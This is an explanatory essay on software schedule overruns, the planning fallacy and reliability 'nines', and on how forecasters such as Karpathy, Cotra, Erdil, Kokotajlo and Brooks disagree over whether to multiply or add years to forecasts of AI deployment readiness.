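# Schedule overruns in software and machine learning, and what they say about when AI will be ready to deploy

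## What is meant by an overrun, the last stretch and readiness for deployment

A schedule overrun is the time a project takes beyond its planners' estimate. Overruns are common in software, and programmers have complained for decades that the last part of a job, once the program mostly runs, takes far longer than it should. People who forecast AI progress have borrowed this complaint because they often face the similar question of how long it will take before anyone can rely on a system that works in a demonstration.

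Some forecasters look at the history of late software and push back their dates for AI readiness, in some cases by a lot. Others doubt that this history tells them much about a technology whose progress they can measure and plot. They disagree partly about the evidence, but a surprising amount of the disagreement comes from the words "late", "finished" and "reliable", each of which has several meanings.

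### Three sayings

In his September 1985 column for *Communications of the ACM*, *Bumper-Sticker Computer Science*, the computer scientist Jon Bentley printed dozens of one-line pieces of advice from readers. Tom Cargill of Bell Labs contributed the rule that the first 90% of the code takes the first 90% of the development time, and the remaining 10% takes "the other 90 percent". Bentley headed it "Rule of Credibility", but programmers now call it the ninety-ninety rule.

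The rule is a joke, with percentages that add up to 180, and shouldn't be taken literally. If it were literally true, a job planned for ten months would take eighteen, and nine of those months would go on the last tenth of the code, written at a ninth of the earlier pace. Bentley told readers to take everything in the column with a grain of salt, and the column contradicts itself, advising readers always to do the hard part first and, directly below, always to do the easy part first. He also warned that the name beside a rule was usually that of the person who sent it in, even if that person credited someone else, so Cargill may or may not have made it up.

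Hofstadter's law, which is six years older, says that a task always takes longer than you expect, even when you allow for Hofstadter's law. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter stated it in his book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), using computer chess as his example. In the early days of computer chess, people estimated that a machine would be world champion in ten years, but ten years later it still seemed more than ten years away. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, eighteen years after the book came out, so anyone who still thought in 1979 that it was more than ten years away was right.

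*Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the source of a well-known warning against optimistic forecasts, also contains a chess forecast that was much too pessimistic about AI. As Davis recalled in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter speculated that no program built only for chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that could do so would need general intelligence, and might prefer to talk about poetry. Davis already considered this disproved when he wrote his review, after an earlier match that Kasparov won.

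A third remark is probably the oldest. The entry *Ninety-Ninety Rule* in the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, ends with a law it attributes, without a source, to Douglas Hartree, that the time from now until a project's completion "tends to become constant". Hartree was an influential early user of computers at Manchester and Cambridge. He died in 1958, according to the biographical note *Douglas Hartree*, so the remark, if it is his, predates Hofstadter's book by more than twenty years.

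The computers of Hartree's day would have given him reason to expect delays. *Were any early computers completed on schedule?* (Barton, 2014) is part of a mailing-list exchange that began when the historian Thomas Haigh asked whether any computer of the 1940s had come into reliable operation roughly when its funders expected. Haigh named well-documented delays to ENIAC, Univac, the Manchester Mark 1 and several more. The only exception suggested was Colossus, the British codebreaking machine. Its designer, Tommy Flowers, promised to try to have the first machine of an improved model ready by June 1944, and his team had it working on the morning of 1 June.

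These sayings are hypotheses, and they conflict. If Cargill's numbers were right, a planner could correct every estimate by multiplying it by 1.8. If Hofstadter's law were right, the multiplied estimate would also be too short. If Hartree's remark were always true, a project six months from completion in January would still be six months from completion in July, and no multiplier would help. None of the sayings came from timing projects, and only records of finished work can show which of them, if any, is close to correct.

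### Measuring an overrun

The basic measure is the *overrun ratio*, which is the actual time divided by the estimate. A project planned for ten months that takes fifteen has a ratio of 1.5, and one that finishes on time has a ratio of 1.0. Cost and effort have overrun ratios too, and these can differ from the schedule ratio. If a project planned for four people over ten months takes six people fifteen months, the schedule ratio is 1.5, but effort rises from 40 person-months to 90, a ratio of 2.25. A manager who hires more people to meet a deadline reduces the schedule overrun by increasing the effort overrun.

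One reason estimates come out low is the *planning fallacy*, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named in 1979. It is the tendency to predict that one's own task will finish sooner than similar tasks have. For example, a team might promise its next release in four months even though its members remember that the last five took about six months each. The bias seems to be specific to one's own work, since outside observers in experiments tend to overestimate how long a task will take.

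Kahneman and Tversky's remedy was to ignore the details of the plan and predict the new project's outcome from those of a *reference class*, a set of finished projects. If the median overrun ratio of twenty comparable releases was 1.5, the four-month promise becomes a six-month forecast. The hard part is deciding which projects are comparable. For a new AI system, the class might be ordinary software, earlier machine learning products or driverless cars, and each would give a different forecast.

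Averages can also mislead when the class has a *fat tail*, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. If nineteen of twenty projects have a ratio of 1.2 and one has a ratio of 9, the median is 1.2 and the mean is about 1.6. A forecaster who uses the median will usually be nearly right but will occasionally be wrong by years.

### Three meanings of "late"

The overrun ratio captures only one kind of lateness, the kind where a builder made a plan and missed it.

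A project can also be slow in its *last stretch*, the work between a system that mostly works and one that its makers can release. Whether the last stretch is slow depends on how the project's time is divided, not on the plan. Suppose a manager expects the last tenth of the code to take half of the time, schedules eighteen months instead of ten, and finishes on schedule. The project has a very slow last stretch and an overrun ratio of 1.0. If every stage instead takes 50% longer than planned, the project is badly late without any special trouble at the end. Part of the humor of the ninety-ninety rule is that it combines the two claims, that the project is late and that its end is slow.

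A result can also be late against an outsider's forecast. Most of the people who expected a computer chess champion within ten years had not promised to build one and were not managing a project to do so. Such a forecast can be wrong even if every project in the field runs to plan, for example because a necessary project started later than the forecaster assumed. The result can also arrive earlier than forecast, whereas builders seldom finish before the date they promised.

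People easily confuse these ideas when arguing about AI. One argument is that forecasts of advanced AI must be too early because software projects overrun and driverless cars needed many years after their first good demonstrations. The first premise is about missed plans, the second is about slow finishes, and the conclusion is about outsiders' forecasts. The conclusion may still be true, but it needs a further step to connect it to the premises. In particular, a forecaster who already expects a slow finish has allowed for it, so adding that delay again would count it twice.

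Whether evidence about project overruns applies to a forecast of AI readiness depends partly on how the forecaster got the date. A *step-by-step forecast* adds up the estimated durations of the tasks that remain, much like a project plan. For example, four years for better search, three for the endgame and three for faster hardware make ten. A *trend forecast* extends a measured curve without listing the remaining tasks. If the best chess program is rated 400 points below the champion and programs have been gaining 50 points a year, the forecast is that a program will match the champion in eight years.

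Forecasters can also correct for overruns either by multiplying the forecast, a *proportional correction*, or by adding a set number of years, a *fixed correction*. In *AI Timelines*, a written dialogue between forecasters from November 2023, one participant took the others to be treating Hofstadter's law as a multiplier, and said that his own version was more like "add three years". For a three-year forecast, doubling and adding three years both give six years. For a twenty-year forecast, doubling gives forty years and adding three gives twenty-three. For a one-year forecast, the fixed correction is larger, giving four years rather than two.

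### Nines, and when a system is ready

Engineers often count reliability in *nines*. A 90% success rate is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three, so each additional nine cuts the failure rate tenfold. These rates correspond to 100, 10 and 1 failures per thousand attempts.

The term entered the argument about AI largely through driverless cars. Andrej Karpathy, who led self-driving at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that progress there was "a march of nines". He said that each nine takes the same amount of work, and that a demonstration that succeeds 90% of the time has only the first. He guessed that his five years at Tesla had covered two or three nines, which would be roughly two years per nine, though this estimate relies on his memory.

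A count of nines means little unless it specifies what counts as a single attempt, such as a task, an hour or a mile. Patel put a human driver's rate at about one mistake per 400,000 miles, or one every seven years. A coding agent with an equally low rate per unit of work would make a mistake much sooner, because it produces code continuously.

How reliable a system must be depends on what a failure costs. A system is *deployment-ready* for a given task and cost of failure when it is reliable enough for people to use it without checking each result. Suppose a system pays invoices, a wrong payment costs $500 on average, and a clerk who would catch every error charges $2 to check one invoice. Checking saves money if more than one payment in 250 is wrong, so the firm should keep the clerk at 99% success and can stop checking at 99.9%. If a wrong payment cost $5,000, the firm should keep the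 clerk even at 99.9%.

The reliability required for deployment varies enormously. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, note that American aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, a reliability of nine nines per hour. They also observe that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant, because a person reviews its work, yet be unacceptable working alone.

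Whether an agent fails predictably matters as well as how often it fails. Suppose two agents both average 90% on ten tasks. One solves nine of the tasks every time and never solves the tenth, while the other solves each task nine times out of ten. Rabanser and colleagues score consistency as (2*p* − 1)², averaged over tasks, where *p* is the share of repeated runs that succeed. The first agent scores 1 and the second 0.64. A firm can learn to give the first agent's bad task to a person, but it has to check everything the second agent does, so only the first is ready to deploy.

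A success rate alone therefore does not show that a system is ready. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) require any claim of reliability to come with a definition of failure, a statement of the operating conditions, and documented evidence. When developers change the model, the prompt or the tools, the evidence for the affected parts expires and they have to test those parts again, which is awkward when new models arrive every few months.

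Forecasters more often use a measure of ability called the *time horizon*, which Kwa, West and colleagues at the evaluation group METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person would take, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) cautions that the time horizon does not measure how long a system can work unattended. The horizon also depends heavily on the success rate chosen. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites METR's estimates of about 55 minutes at 50% success and about 20 minutes at 80% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model that newer ones have far surpassed. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% cut the horizon by almost two thirds, and 80% is still short of the first "nine" of reliability, which is 90%.

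### Four dates

A system can be considered done on at least four different dates: when it is first demonstrated, when it performs dependably, when the public can first use it, and when it is widely used. Historians have the same trouble dating past systems. In the 2014 exchange about early computers, Paul Ceruzzi doubted that most of them had a completion date at all, since they "eased themselves into operation". Barton added that when he joined the British manufacturer ICL in the mid-1970s, every machine on the shop floor was different because the design engineers kept coming downstairs to improve them.

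Driverless cars show how much the possible start and end dates of a delay can vary. Patel asked Karpathy why the technology had taken a decade, and Karpathy disputed both the start and the end of that period. Carnegie Mellon University had a truck driving itself on roads in 1986, and Karpathy had a flawless ride around Palo Alto in an early Waymo car in about 2014, so the start was either much earlier than Patel's or depends on which demonstration one counts. Karpathy would call the work done only when self-driving is so widespread that people no longer need a licence, and by that standard it was unfinished in 2025. Counting from a flawless ride to the first paying passenger gives a much shorter delay.

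The dates also need not come in order. Rabanser and colleagues point out that coding assistants went into wide use while they were still unreliable, because programmers read the output before it takes effect. Systems that act alone ought to perform dependably before release. The dispute over software overruns is mainly about the first three dates. Wide use also depends on prices, laws and habits, which can delay adoption of a system that has worked perfectly for years.

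Forecasters fall roughly into two groups on how much time to add for the gap between a demonstration and dependable performance. Some would lengthen any AI forecast in proportion to its length, and Karpathy's march of nines gives them a reason to expect the finishing work to take a long time. Others would add a few years at most, and only to step-by-step forecasts, not trend forecasts. One participant in *AI Timelines* also expected AI to do much of the finishing work itself.

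## The case for lengthening AI forecasts in proportion

Some forecasters would multiply the time until an AI system is ready, much as a careful manager might double a programmer's estimate. The people who argue for longer forecasts come at the question from different directions, and most of them defend only part of the case. Put together, it goes roughly like this, with the section that examines each premise in parentheses:

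1. Software projects overrun in proportion to their length, so a long project is late by more years than a short one ("How late software projects run").
2. Getting from a good demonstration to dependable performance takes a lot of work, because each added nine of reliability costs about as much as the one before ("Why finishing takes long and what each added nine costs").
3. Machine learning products follow the same pattern, especially where failures are expensive ("From demonstration to dependable use in machine learning" and "Driverless cars as the test case").
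4. AI tools won't do enough of the finishing work to break the pattern ("Whether AI shortens the finishing work").
5. Forecasters haven't already allowed for these delays, so AI results tend to arrive later than they predict ("Whether past AI forecasts came true late or early").
6. What is true of project plans is also true of AI forecasts, including those that extend a trend ("The case for limiting the correction").

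The conclusion is that forecasters should multiply their estimate of the time until an AI system is ready to deploy by some factor greater than one. "One deployment forecast worked under each view" gives an example with numbers. Several of the premises could be true and still justify adding only a fixed number of years, so it matters which premises each supporter defends.

### The decade of agents

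In 2025 people in the industry were talking about the year of agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Karpathy thought "the decade of agents" was more accurate. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Patel asked him what would take ten years, and Karpathy answered, "Actually making it work."

Karpathy used "agent" to mean something like an employee or an intern whom a company would hire. In October 2025 he was using coding agents every day and found them impressive, but he didn't think anyone could hire one. He thought they weren't intelligent enough, were poor at operating a computer, and couldn't remember what a user had told them. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, says coding agents "got really good" in November 2025, so Karpathy's criticisms describe agents from just before a large improvement.

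When Patel asked why he had estimated ten years rather than one or fifty, Karpathy said he was going by intuition, after about fifteen years of hearing predictions in the field and seeing how they turned out. The problems looked solvable but difficult to him, and when he averaged it out, it felt like a decade.

That intuition came partly from a project that started too early. At OpenAI, Karpathy had worked on an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. It was supposed to learn from rewards, but an agent that presses keys mostly at random almost never earns one, so it had almost nothing to learn from. Researchers now build such agents on top of large language models, which didn't exist then. If Karpathy's team had made a step-by-step forecast, it would probably have left out the largest step, which was developing those models.

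Karpathy's other experience was in self-driving, where he learned to be "very unimpressed by demos". He thinks the gap between demonstration and product is widest where failure does serious harm, and he includes production software in that category. A mistake there can leak the Social Security numbers of hundreds of millions of people, and he called the possible harm "almost unbounded". He exempted only "vibe coding", where someone has an AI write a casual program on which little depends. He also pointed out that software engineering covers a much wider range of work than driving, which is one task among thousands.

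This is a good argument for expecting a long delay, but less clearly one for expecting a *proportional* delay. Suppose a team takes three years to build a demonstration that works 90% of the time, and its customers need 99.99%, which is three more nines. If each nine takes as long as the first, the finished system arrives after twelve years, four times as long as the demonstration took. A team that reached 90% in one year would finish in four, so the multiplier is the same for both teams.

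But Karpathy's experience at Tesla suggests a rate of roughly two years per nine. If that rate holds however long the demonstration took, three more nines add a fixed six years to any forecast, so the first team finishes in nine years and the second in seven. Karpathy said that each nine takes as much work as the last, but that could be true even if every nine takes more work in a project that was slow to begin with.

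### Laboratory results and economic value

In the 2023 dialogue *AI Timelines*, the host, Oliver Habryka, asked three participants when AI systems would be able to replace 99% of the fully remote jobs of the time. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, gave a median of 4 years (about 2027). Ajeya Cotra of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy gave 13 years (about 2036), and Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch gave 40 (about 2063). Because Habryka asked when the jobs could be automated, not when employers would automate them, the tenfold range shouldn't reflect different views about how quickly firms adopt new technology.

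Cotra began her case for a longer forecast by saying that she had been consistently wrong since 2020 about how well impressive lab capabilities would turn into high economic value. The products she had naively pictured in 2021 seemed to her to have arrived only in 2023. She thought this was because reality has a lot of detail and making things work is "a huge pain". Kokotajlo agreed that products had been slow to arrive, but he thought this justified adding only a few years.

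She also said that the language models of 2023 were bad at learning a new skill from a few examples and behaved erratically when given strange inputs. Cotra thought both problems could be solved, but that each would take larger models and more tinkering than Kokotajlo expected. She compared them to computer vision for self-driving cars, which five or ten years earlier had seemed good enough except in rare or hostile situations. Developers then had to make the vision systems much bigger and do a lot more work on the cars before the cars started to become viable.

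Her most general argument was that when a forecast is as short as four years, doubt on almost any point makes a longer time more likely and can do little to make a shorter one more likely. Suppose three independent problems stand in the way, and a forecaster gives each an 80% chance of being solved within four years. The chance that researchers solve all three in time is then only about 51%.

Erdil asked Cotra why she didn't apply the same reasoning to twenty years. She said it wouldn't be crazy to do so, but that there are many more examples of big, difficult, society-wide changes happening over twenty years than over four. If each problem in the calculation has a 98% chance of being solved within twenty years, the chance that all three are solved is 94%, so the doubts about each one make little difference.

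So Cotra's argument counts much more against short forecasts than long ones, whereas a proportional correction lengthens all forecasts by the same factor. She told Kokotajlo that his timetable left little room for Hofstadter's law, and she gave his scenario a 25% probability, compared with his 50%, but she didn't say he should multiply his forecast. Kokotajlo attributed the multiplier to both Cotra and Erdil, but only Erdil explicitly accepted it.

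### Erdil's multiplier

Erdil said he would lengthen any forecast, not only one about AI, by multiplying it. Adding a fixed number of years seemed "pretty bad" to him unless the forecaster had a strong reason specific to the field.

He didn't defend this at length, but there is a sensible reason for it. Suppose a forecaster thinks research moves twice as fast as it does. Every duration they estimate will be half as long as it should be, so a five-year forecast will be five years too short and a twenty-year forecast will be twenty years too short. If they get the speed right but forget a three-year task, both forecasts will be three years too short. Whether to multiply a forecast or add a fixed number of years to it depends on which mistake forecasters usually make.

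Erdil measured a past forecast in this way during the dialogue. He understood, from a second-hand account of the book, that the roboticist Hans Moravec had predicted in 1988 that AI would match the human brain's performance by around 2010. Cotra thought the prediction was looking very good. Erdil replied that if AI reached that level around 2037, as her own median implied, Moravec would have been off by about a factor of two. Moravec had forecast a wait of 22 years, and the actual wait would be 49. Adding three years to his date would have given 2013, which wouldn't have helped much. The ratio could change, since 2037 is itself a forecast.

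Erdil got his 40 years by doubting the kind of model that Cotra and Kokotajlo used, not by multiplying something like Cotra's 13. Such models predict progress from the computing power available for training. Erdil said that if he trusted one, he would more or less agree with Cotra about remote jobs. But he gave only a 50% chance that such a model had captured all or most of what mattered. If it hadn't, he saw no other clear path to the result, and his forecast became much longer.

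Doubt about a forecasting model can make the median forecast much later. Suppose the model gives a 90% chance of automation within 40 years, and the chance is only 10% if the model is wrong. If the model is as likely to be right as wrong, the overall chance is 50%, so the median is 40 years. These percentages are made up, but the shape fits Erdil's description of his own distribution. He gave a one-in-three chance that automation would take more than 75 years and a one-in-five chance that it would take more than 175. Most of the difference between his forecast and Cotra's seems to come from doubt about the model rather than an allowance for overruns.

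Erdil expected the intervening decades to be "a boring process of engineering" in which people gradually fixed the systems' faults. He thought AI would be valuable but would keep failing in bizarre ways, such as losing track of a long chain of reasoning. Kokotajlo asked why this should take thirty years rather than three or three hundred. Erdil said his median wasn't easy to justify and that he was essentially stating the odds at which he would bet. That answer is honest but gives someone who doesn't share his intuition little reason to adopt his number. AI has since progressed faster than he expected in parts of his scenario.

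Erdil still had a long forecast in April 2025, when *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* put his median at 30 to 35 years or more until annual US economic growth exceeds 5%. The 40-year figure was for a different question, so this one isn't an update of it. Growth also requires people to use the technology. In the 2023 dialogue, Erdil said that even perfect digital copies of a productive worker would take a few years, and maybe as long as a decade, to transform the economy, because people wouldn't start using them immediately.

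### Brooks on deployment

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who co-founded a company that has put 55 million cleaning robots in people's homes, thinks a few years is far too short. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026), he separates four speeds that he believes people confuse. A new research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. Hype spreads much faster. Mass adoption of a well-engineered product takes another twenty years or more for software, and longer for hardware. Reshaping the world's economy takes over fifty years of use at scale.

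In Brooks's account, a gold rush often follows once an idea works in the laboratory, with major improvements every six months or so. Someone who watches this happen may mistakenly expect the economy to change just as quickly. The gold rush is a short period within a long history. Researchers published the first computational model of a neuron in 1943, and by Brooks's count today's language models took sixty years to develop.

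Brooks argues that the delay applies to software too, even though another copy costs almost nothing. Businesses have to reorganize their work around a new program, he says, and many would rather wait and see how it goes for others, or not change at all. His example is the operating system Unix, which Bell Labs started developing in 1969. The free version, Linux, dates from 1991 and was well known to computer science students within five years, but Microsoft didn't adopt it until 2012. Linux now runs most servers and billions of phones. It's a good example, but Brooks chose it himself, and he doesn't count how many programs spread faster.

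Brooks's forecasts deserve more attention than most because he checks them against what happened. On January 1, 2018, he published a long list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. In the eighth review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that they had held up well but that he had been "a little too optimistic" overall. Many readers in 2018 had thought him very pessimistic. This roughly matches Hofstadter's law, since he deliberately allowed for delay and still didn't allow enough.

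Some of the delays had nothing to do with the technology. Brooks had predicted that tourist flights to the edge of space would be running more than once a week by 2026. Blue Origin had ambitious plans to expand, but in January 2026 it paused its tourist flights for two years to concentrate on the Moon. Project plans rarely allow for outside events, which Brooks says in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* happen all the time and usually delay deployment.

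The scorecard is a weaker test than it looks, however, because most of its predictions are that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year, which holds even if the technology never arrives. Brooks predicted in 2018 that a robot able to help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, would come no earlier than 2028. In July 2026 he declared himself right, because nobody had a solid demonstration of even one of those tasks. The lack of a demonstration shows that he was right to doubt anyone who promised such a robot sooner, but it is little evidence on whether a forecaster should double the predicted wait or add five years to it.

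Brooks also reported a large miss in the other direction: he hadn't foreseen how quickly SpaceX would increase flights of its Falcon 9 rocket. It had flown 46 times when he made his predictions and 582 times by the start of 2026, a growth rate of about 38% a year for eight years. A company can evidently deploy a complicated machine quickly when it controls the product and is also its biggest customer.

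Brooks would have forecasters work out which of the four speeds applies and use its history, rather than apply a multiplier. His figure of twenty years for software refers to wide use, so forecasters shouldn't simply add it to an estimate of when a system will be ready to deploy. For language models, he expects that sensible deployments will need a lot of machinery to constrain the models, and that for most applications nobody has invented it yet. If he is right, the final stage before deployment includes research, which is harder to schedule than debugging.

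### People and organizations

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton who debated Kokotajlo on Limitless Podcast, thinks most of the delay will come from people. He and two researchers who share his position, Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani, accept that AI is transformative and that its abilities will keep improving quickly. But they argue that how fast it reshapes society will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on what the systems can do.

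This version of the case has the advantage of not assuming that AI progress will be slow. A hospital that could buy a dependable diagnostic system in 2028 might still need until 2035 to retrain its staff, renegotiate its contracts and agree with its insurers about who pays for a mistake. A better model in 2029 wouldn't speed up most of that work. Karpathy made a similar point when he told Patel that law, insurance and public opinion are among the things that have to catch up. He also wondered what the equivalent of people putting a traffic cone on a driverless car would be for other kinds of AI.

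But this argument supports lengthening only some forecasts. If the delay comes from how slowly organizations change, it pushes back the date when AI transforms medicine by years without affecting when a dependable diagnostic system exists. There is also no obvious reason for the delay to be proportional, since retraining a hospital's staff takes about as long whether the system took three years to build or thirty.

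### "AI is different"

A reader of Brooks's essay on the four speeds objected in the comments that technology cycles seem to be getting shorter. The reader said cars took fifty years to become commonplace, but generative AI might take ten. Someone replying as the essay's author called this the "this time is different" mistake and said everyone in the essay's examples had made it too.

Most project teams think their project is unlike the others. This contributes to the planning fallacy by giving them an excuse to ignore what happened to other teams. If 80% of the teams that finish late and 80% of the teams that finish on time had thought their project was unusual, knowing that a team thinks this wouldn't help you predict whether it will be late. The people who build AI may be right that AI is different, but their saying so isn't evidence unless people who say it are right more often than people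 who don't.

The reply works against a general feeling that this case is different, but not against a specific difference that someone can check. Patel offered Karpathy several of these. Self-driving teams spent much of their time on basic perception and common sense, which new products now get from existing models. Another copy of a model is also cheap to run, while another driverless taxi requires a whole car. Karpathy doubted that existing models gave developers as much as Patel suggested, since they still made plenty of mistakes. Although he gets many of his intuitions from self-driving cars, he conceded the second point, saying that bits are "a million times easier" than anything physical and that he would expect much faster adoption.

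## The case for limiting the correction

There are two arguments for a smaller correction, and a forecaster can accept one without the other. Daniel Kokotajlo thinks overruns come from a bias in planning, so a forecast that isn't a plan needs no allowance for them. Paul Christiano argues that the long wait for driverless cars may be a poor guide to other uses of AI, because one rare mistake in driving can kill someone, while most jobs leave time to check and try again.

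### Plans and trends

In the dialogue Habryka hosted, Kokotajlo said that Hofstadter's law is basically the planning fallacy, and that it applies to step-by-step forecasts but not to trend forecasts. He said that nobody looks at a graph of solar power's exponential growth and halves the slope to allow for Hofstadter's law.

He didn't say why that would be wrong, but one reason is that a measured trend already includes the effect of past delays. Suppose the world's solar capacity has doubled every three years. A forecaster who extends the line expects eight times today's capacity after three doublings, or nine years. Doubling the wait to allow for delays gives eighteen years, which implies that capacity will now double only every six years. But factories also opened late and permits also got stuck during the years used to measure the trend, so doubling the wait counts such delays twice.

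A plan contains no such history. If a team adds up four months for design, six for coding and two for testing, each figure comes from imagining the work. The total leaves no time for the lead engineer quitting in March unless somebody imagined that too.

Kokotajlo thought that short AI scenarios look more like plans and long ones more like extended trends, so he doubled the expected time only for the short ones. He could easily picture AI automating remote jobs in 2025, two years away, so he doubled the wait and gave 2027 as his median. He was open to adding a few more years, but found it very implausible that he should add something like fifteen.

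The table applies the competing corrections to three made-up scenarios, of which only the two-year one rests on a list of steps.

| Uncorrected wait | Double everything | Add three years | Double only the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 4 years | 5 years | 4 years |
| 10 years | 20 years | 13 years | 10 years |
| 30 years | 60 years | 33 years | 30 years |

For the two-year scenario, the choice of correction hardly matters, but for the thirty-year scenario it matters enormously.

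Under Kokotajlo's rule, a six-year plan becomes a twelve-year forecast while an eight-year trend forecast stays at eight, so the scenario that looked faster ends up slower. The result depends on whether a forecast is classed as a plan or a trend, and most forecasts combine the two.

### How a multiplier can become a fixed number of years

Splitting a forecast into its parts removes some of the awkwardness. Suppose a forecaster extends a trend to the date when a model will be capable enough, then adds three years for finishing tasks such as testing and connecting it to customers' systems. If such tasks usually take twice as long as planned, the forecaster should add three more years. A five-year forecast, with two years of trend and three of finishing, then becomes eight years, while a twenty-year forecast, with seventeen years of trend and three of finishing, becomes twenty-three.

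So adding three years to a forecast can be the same as applying a multiplier to only the finishing work, which takes about the same time in every forecast. This would be the kind of field-specific reason Erdil asked for, provided the finishing work doesn't take longer for systems that were harder to build.

Kokotajlo admitted in the dialogue that he had fallen for the planning fallacy. He had assumed that if there was a fastest route to advanced AI, at least one lab would take it "with gusto", but the labs turned out to be slower and less single-minded. He thought this mistake had made his forecast too early by a few years at most, because slow labs don't change how much computing power the training needs. That argument assumes the date depends mostly on when someone can assemble that much computing power. Erdil doubted models that assume this, so he had less reason to accept the limit.

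### Surprises in both directions

In the comments under the dialogue, a reader mentioned adding "fudge factors" to forecasts to allow for unknown obstacles. Kokotajlo replied that unknowns are separate from the planning fallacy and should make a forecaster less certain in both directions, because they could speed progress up as well as slow it down. He added that many people make the "huge mistake" of allowing only for obstacles.

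His argument is slightly weaker than this suggests, because balanced surprises can lengthen the average wait even when they give no reason to move the median. A ten-year wait can't shrink by more than ten years, but it can grow by any amount. Suppose a forecaster expects a ten-year wait, and an unknown breakthrough that halves it is as likely as an unknown obstacle that doubles it. The wait is then either five years or twenty, and the average is 12.5 years. That is still much less than the 20 years the forecaster would get by doubling the estimate.

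The reader replied that surprises are mostly bad in civil engineering and consumer product launches, but seem balanced or even favorable in computer chips and solar panels. Kokotajlo attributed the difference to the forecasting method rather than the fields themselves, because people forecast bridges and product launches by planning them. If he is right, someone who predicted bridge costs from the records of a hundred earlier bridges would overestimate as often as they underestimated.

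The reader's examples are troubling for forecasts of AI readiness, though. Making a model dependable enough for customers is a lot like bringing a consumer product to market, and forecasters usually estimate that stage by imagining the tasks.

### What the experiments found

Kokotajlo's argument relies on a claim from psychology, that people underestimate durations because they imagine steps. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) ran the best-known tests of this claim in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*. They asked 37 psychology students when they would submit their honors theses. The average best guess was 33.9 days and the average actual time was 55.5 days, an overrun ratio of about 1.6. Fewer than a third of the students finished by the date they had given. Fewer than half finished even by the date they gave when asked to assume that everything went as badly as it possibly could.

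The essay *Planning Fallacy* recounts a starker result that the same three psychologists reported in 1995. They asked students for the dates by which they thought they were 50%, 75% and 99% likely to have finished an academic project. Only 13% finished by their 50% date, 19% by their 75% date and 45% by their 99% date, so even the 99% dates were slightly too early to be accurate 50% dates.

*Backward planning*, a later paper on the same problem, cites studies that found the bias across a wide range of personal, academic and work tasks, not just student essays.

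One of the 1994 experiments helps in choosing whether to multiply or add, although the psychologists didn't design it for that. They gave students a computer assignment that took about an hour, and randomly set the deadline at one week or two. Students with one week predicted on average that they would finish in 3.9 days and took 4.3. Students with two weeks predicted 7.9 days and took 9.1. The average miss tripled, from 0.4 days to 1.2, while the overrun ratio rose only from 1.10 to 1.15. This gives some support to Erdil's multiplier, at least where people are planning their own work. But students who take days to finish an hour's work are mostly putting it off, and AI labs presumably do less of that.

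Buehler and colleagues had students think aloud while predicting when they would finish a school project. On average, 74% of a student's thoughts were about the future, and almost all of those were plans for getting the work done. Only 3% of all thoughts were about problems that might come up, and 7% were about past experience. This fits Kokotajlo's account well, except that the students who mentioned their past experience were not significantly more likely to finish on time.

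*Planning Fallacy* also describes a study of Christmas shopping, which is better evidence on this point because the researchers changed how people planned. Shoppers who wrote down exactly where, when and how they would shop expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while those who only gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. Imagining the task in more detail made the forecasts worse but didn't change when people finished, which ought to worry anyone who forecasts AI by writing a month-by-month scenario.

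The psychologists found a way to remove the average bias from students' predictions, but it didn't make individual predictions more accurate. Students who only recalled how late they had finished past assignments were still too optimistic. Students who also had to explain how the new assignment could finish just as late predicted 7.0 days on average and took 7.0. Yet a typical prediction in that group was off by 1.9 days, about the same as the 1.8 days for students who got no help, because some students were now too pessimistic and offset those who were too optimistic. A multiplier on AI forecasts could likewise make them right on average while leaving each forecast as unreliable as before.

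### Whether AI forecasters are planners

The bias may affect people who plan their own work but not people who forecast other people's. In a further experiment, 123 new students each predicted when one of the earlier participants would finish the computer assignment. The participants had predicted 5.5 days for themselves and had taken 6.8. The observers predicted 8.5 days, so they overestimated by slightly more than the participants had underestimated, and they were no more accurate overall.

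*Planning Fallacy* advises asking an experienced outsider, who is often much more accurate than the planners. The 1994 observers were other students, so they may not be a fair test of that advice. Buehler and colleagues also warned that observers won't always be too pessimistic. These observers were too pessimistic because they relied on the participants' past habits, and the participants happened to finish this assignment earlier than usual. When a task goes worse than its predecessors, observers should be too optimistic as well.

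AI forecasters don't fit neatly on either side. Cotra and Erdil were outsiders. Kokotajlo was on a team at OpenAI that worked on making models more capable, so he was partly forecasting his own employer's work. Cotra thought it possible that he expected results within a few years just because he could picture how to get them, which she considered a poor guide to real events. He once offered the others a six-stage scenario in the form of a plan, running from a better model in early 2024 to superintelligence in the third quarter of 2026. He later said it was a thought experiment and not his median.

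Kokotajlo's argument implies such forecasts need correcting. In 2025 he and several others published AI 2027, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress. When a critic brought up Hofstadter's law, one of its authors called it a reasonable criticism to the extent that they had reached their dates by something like planning.

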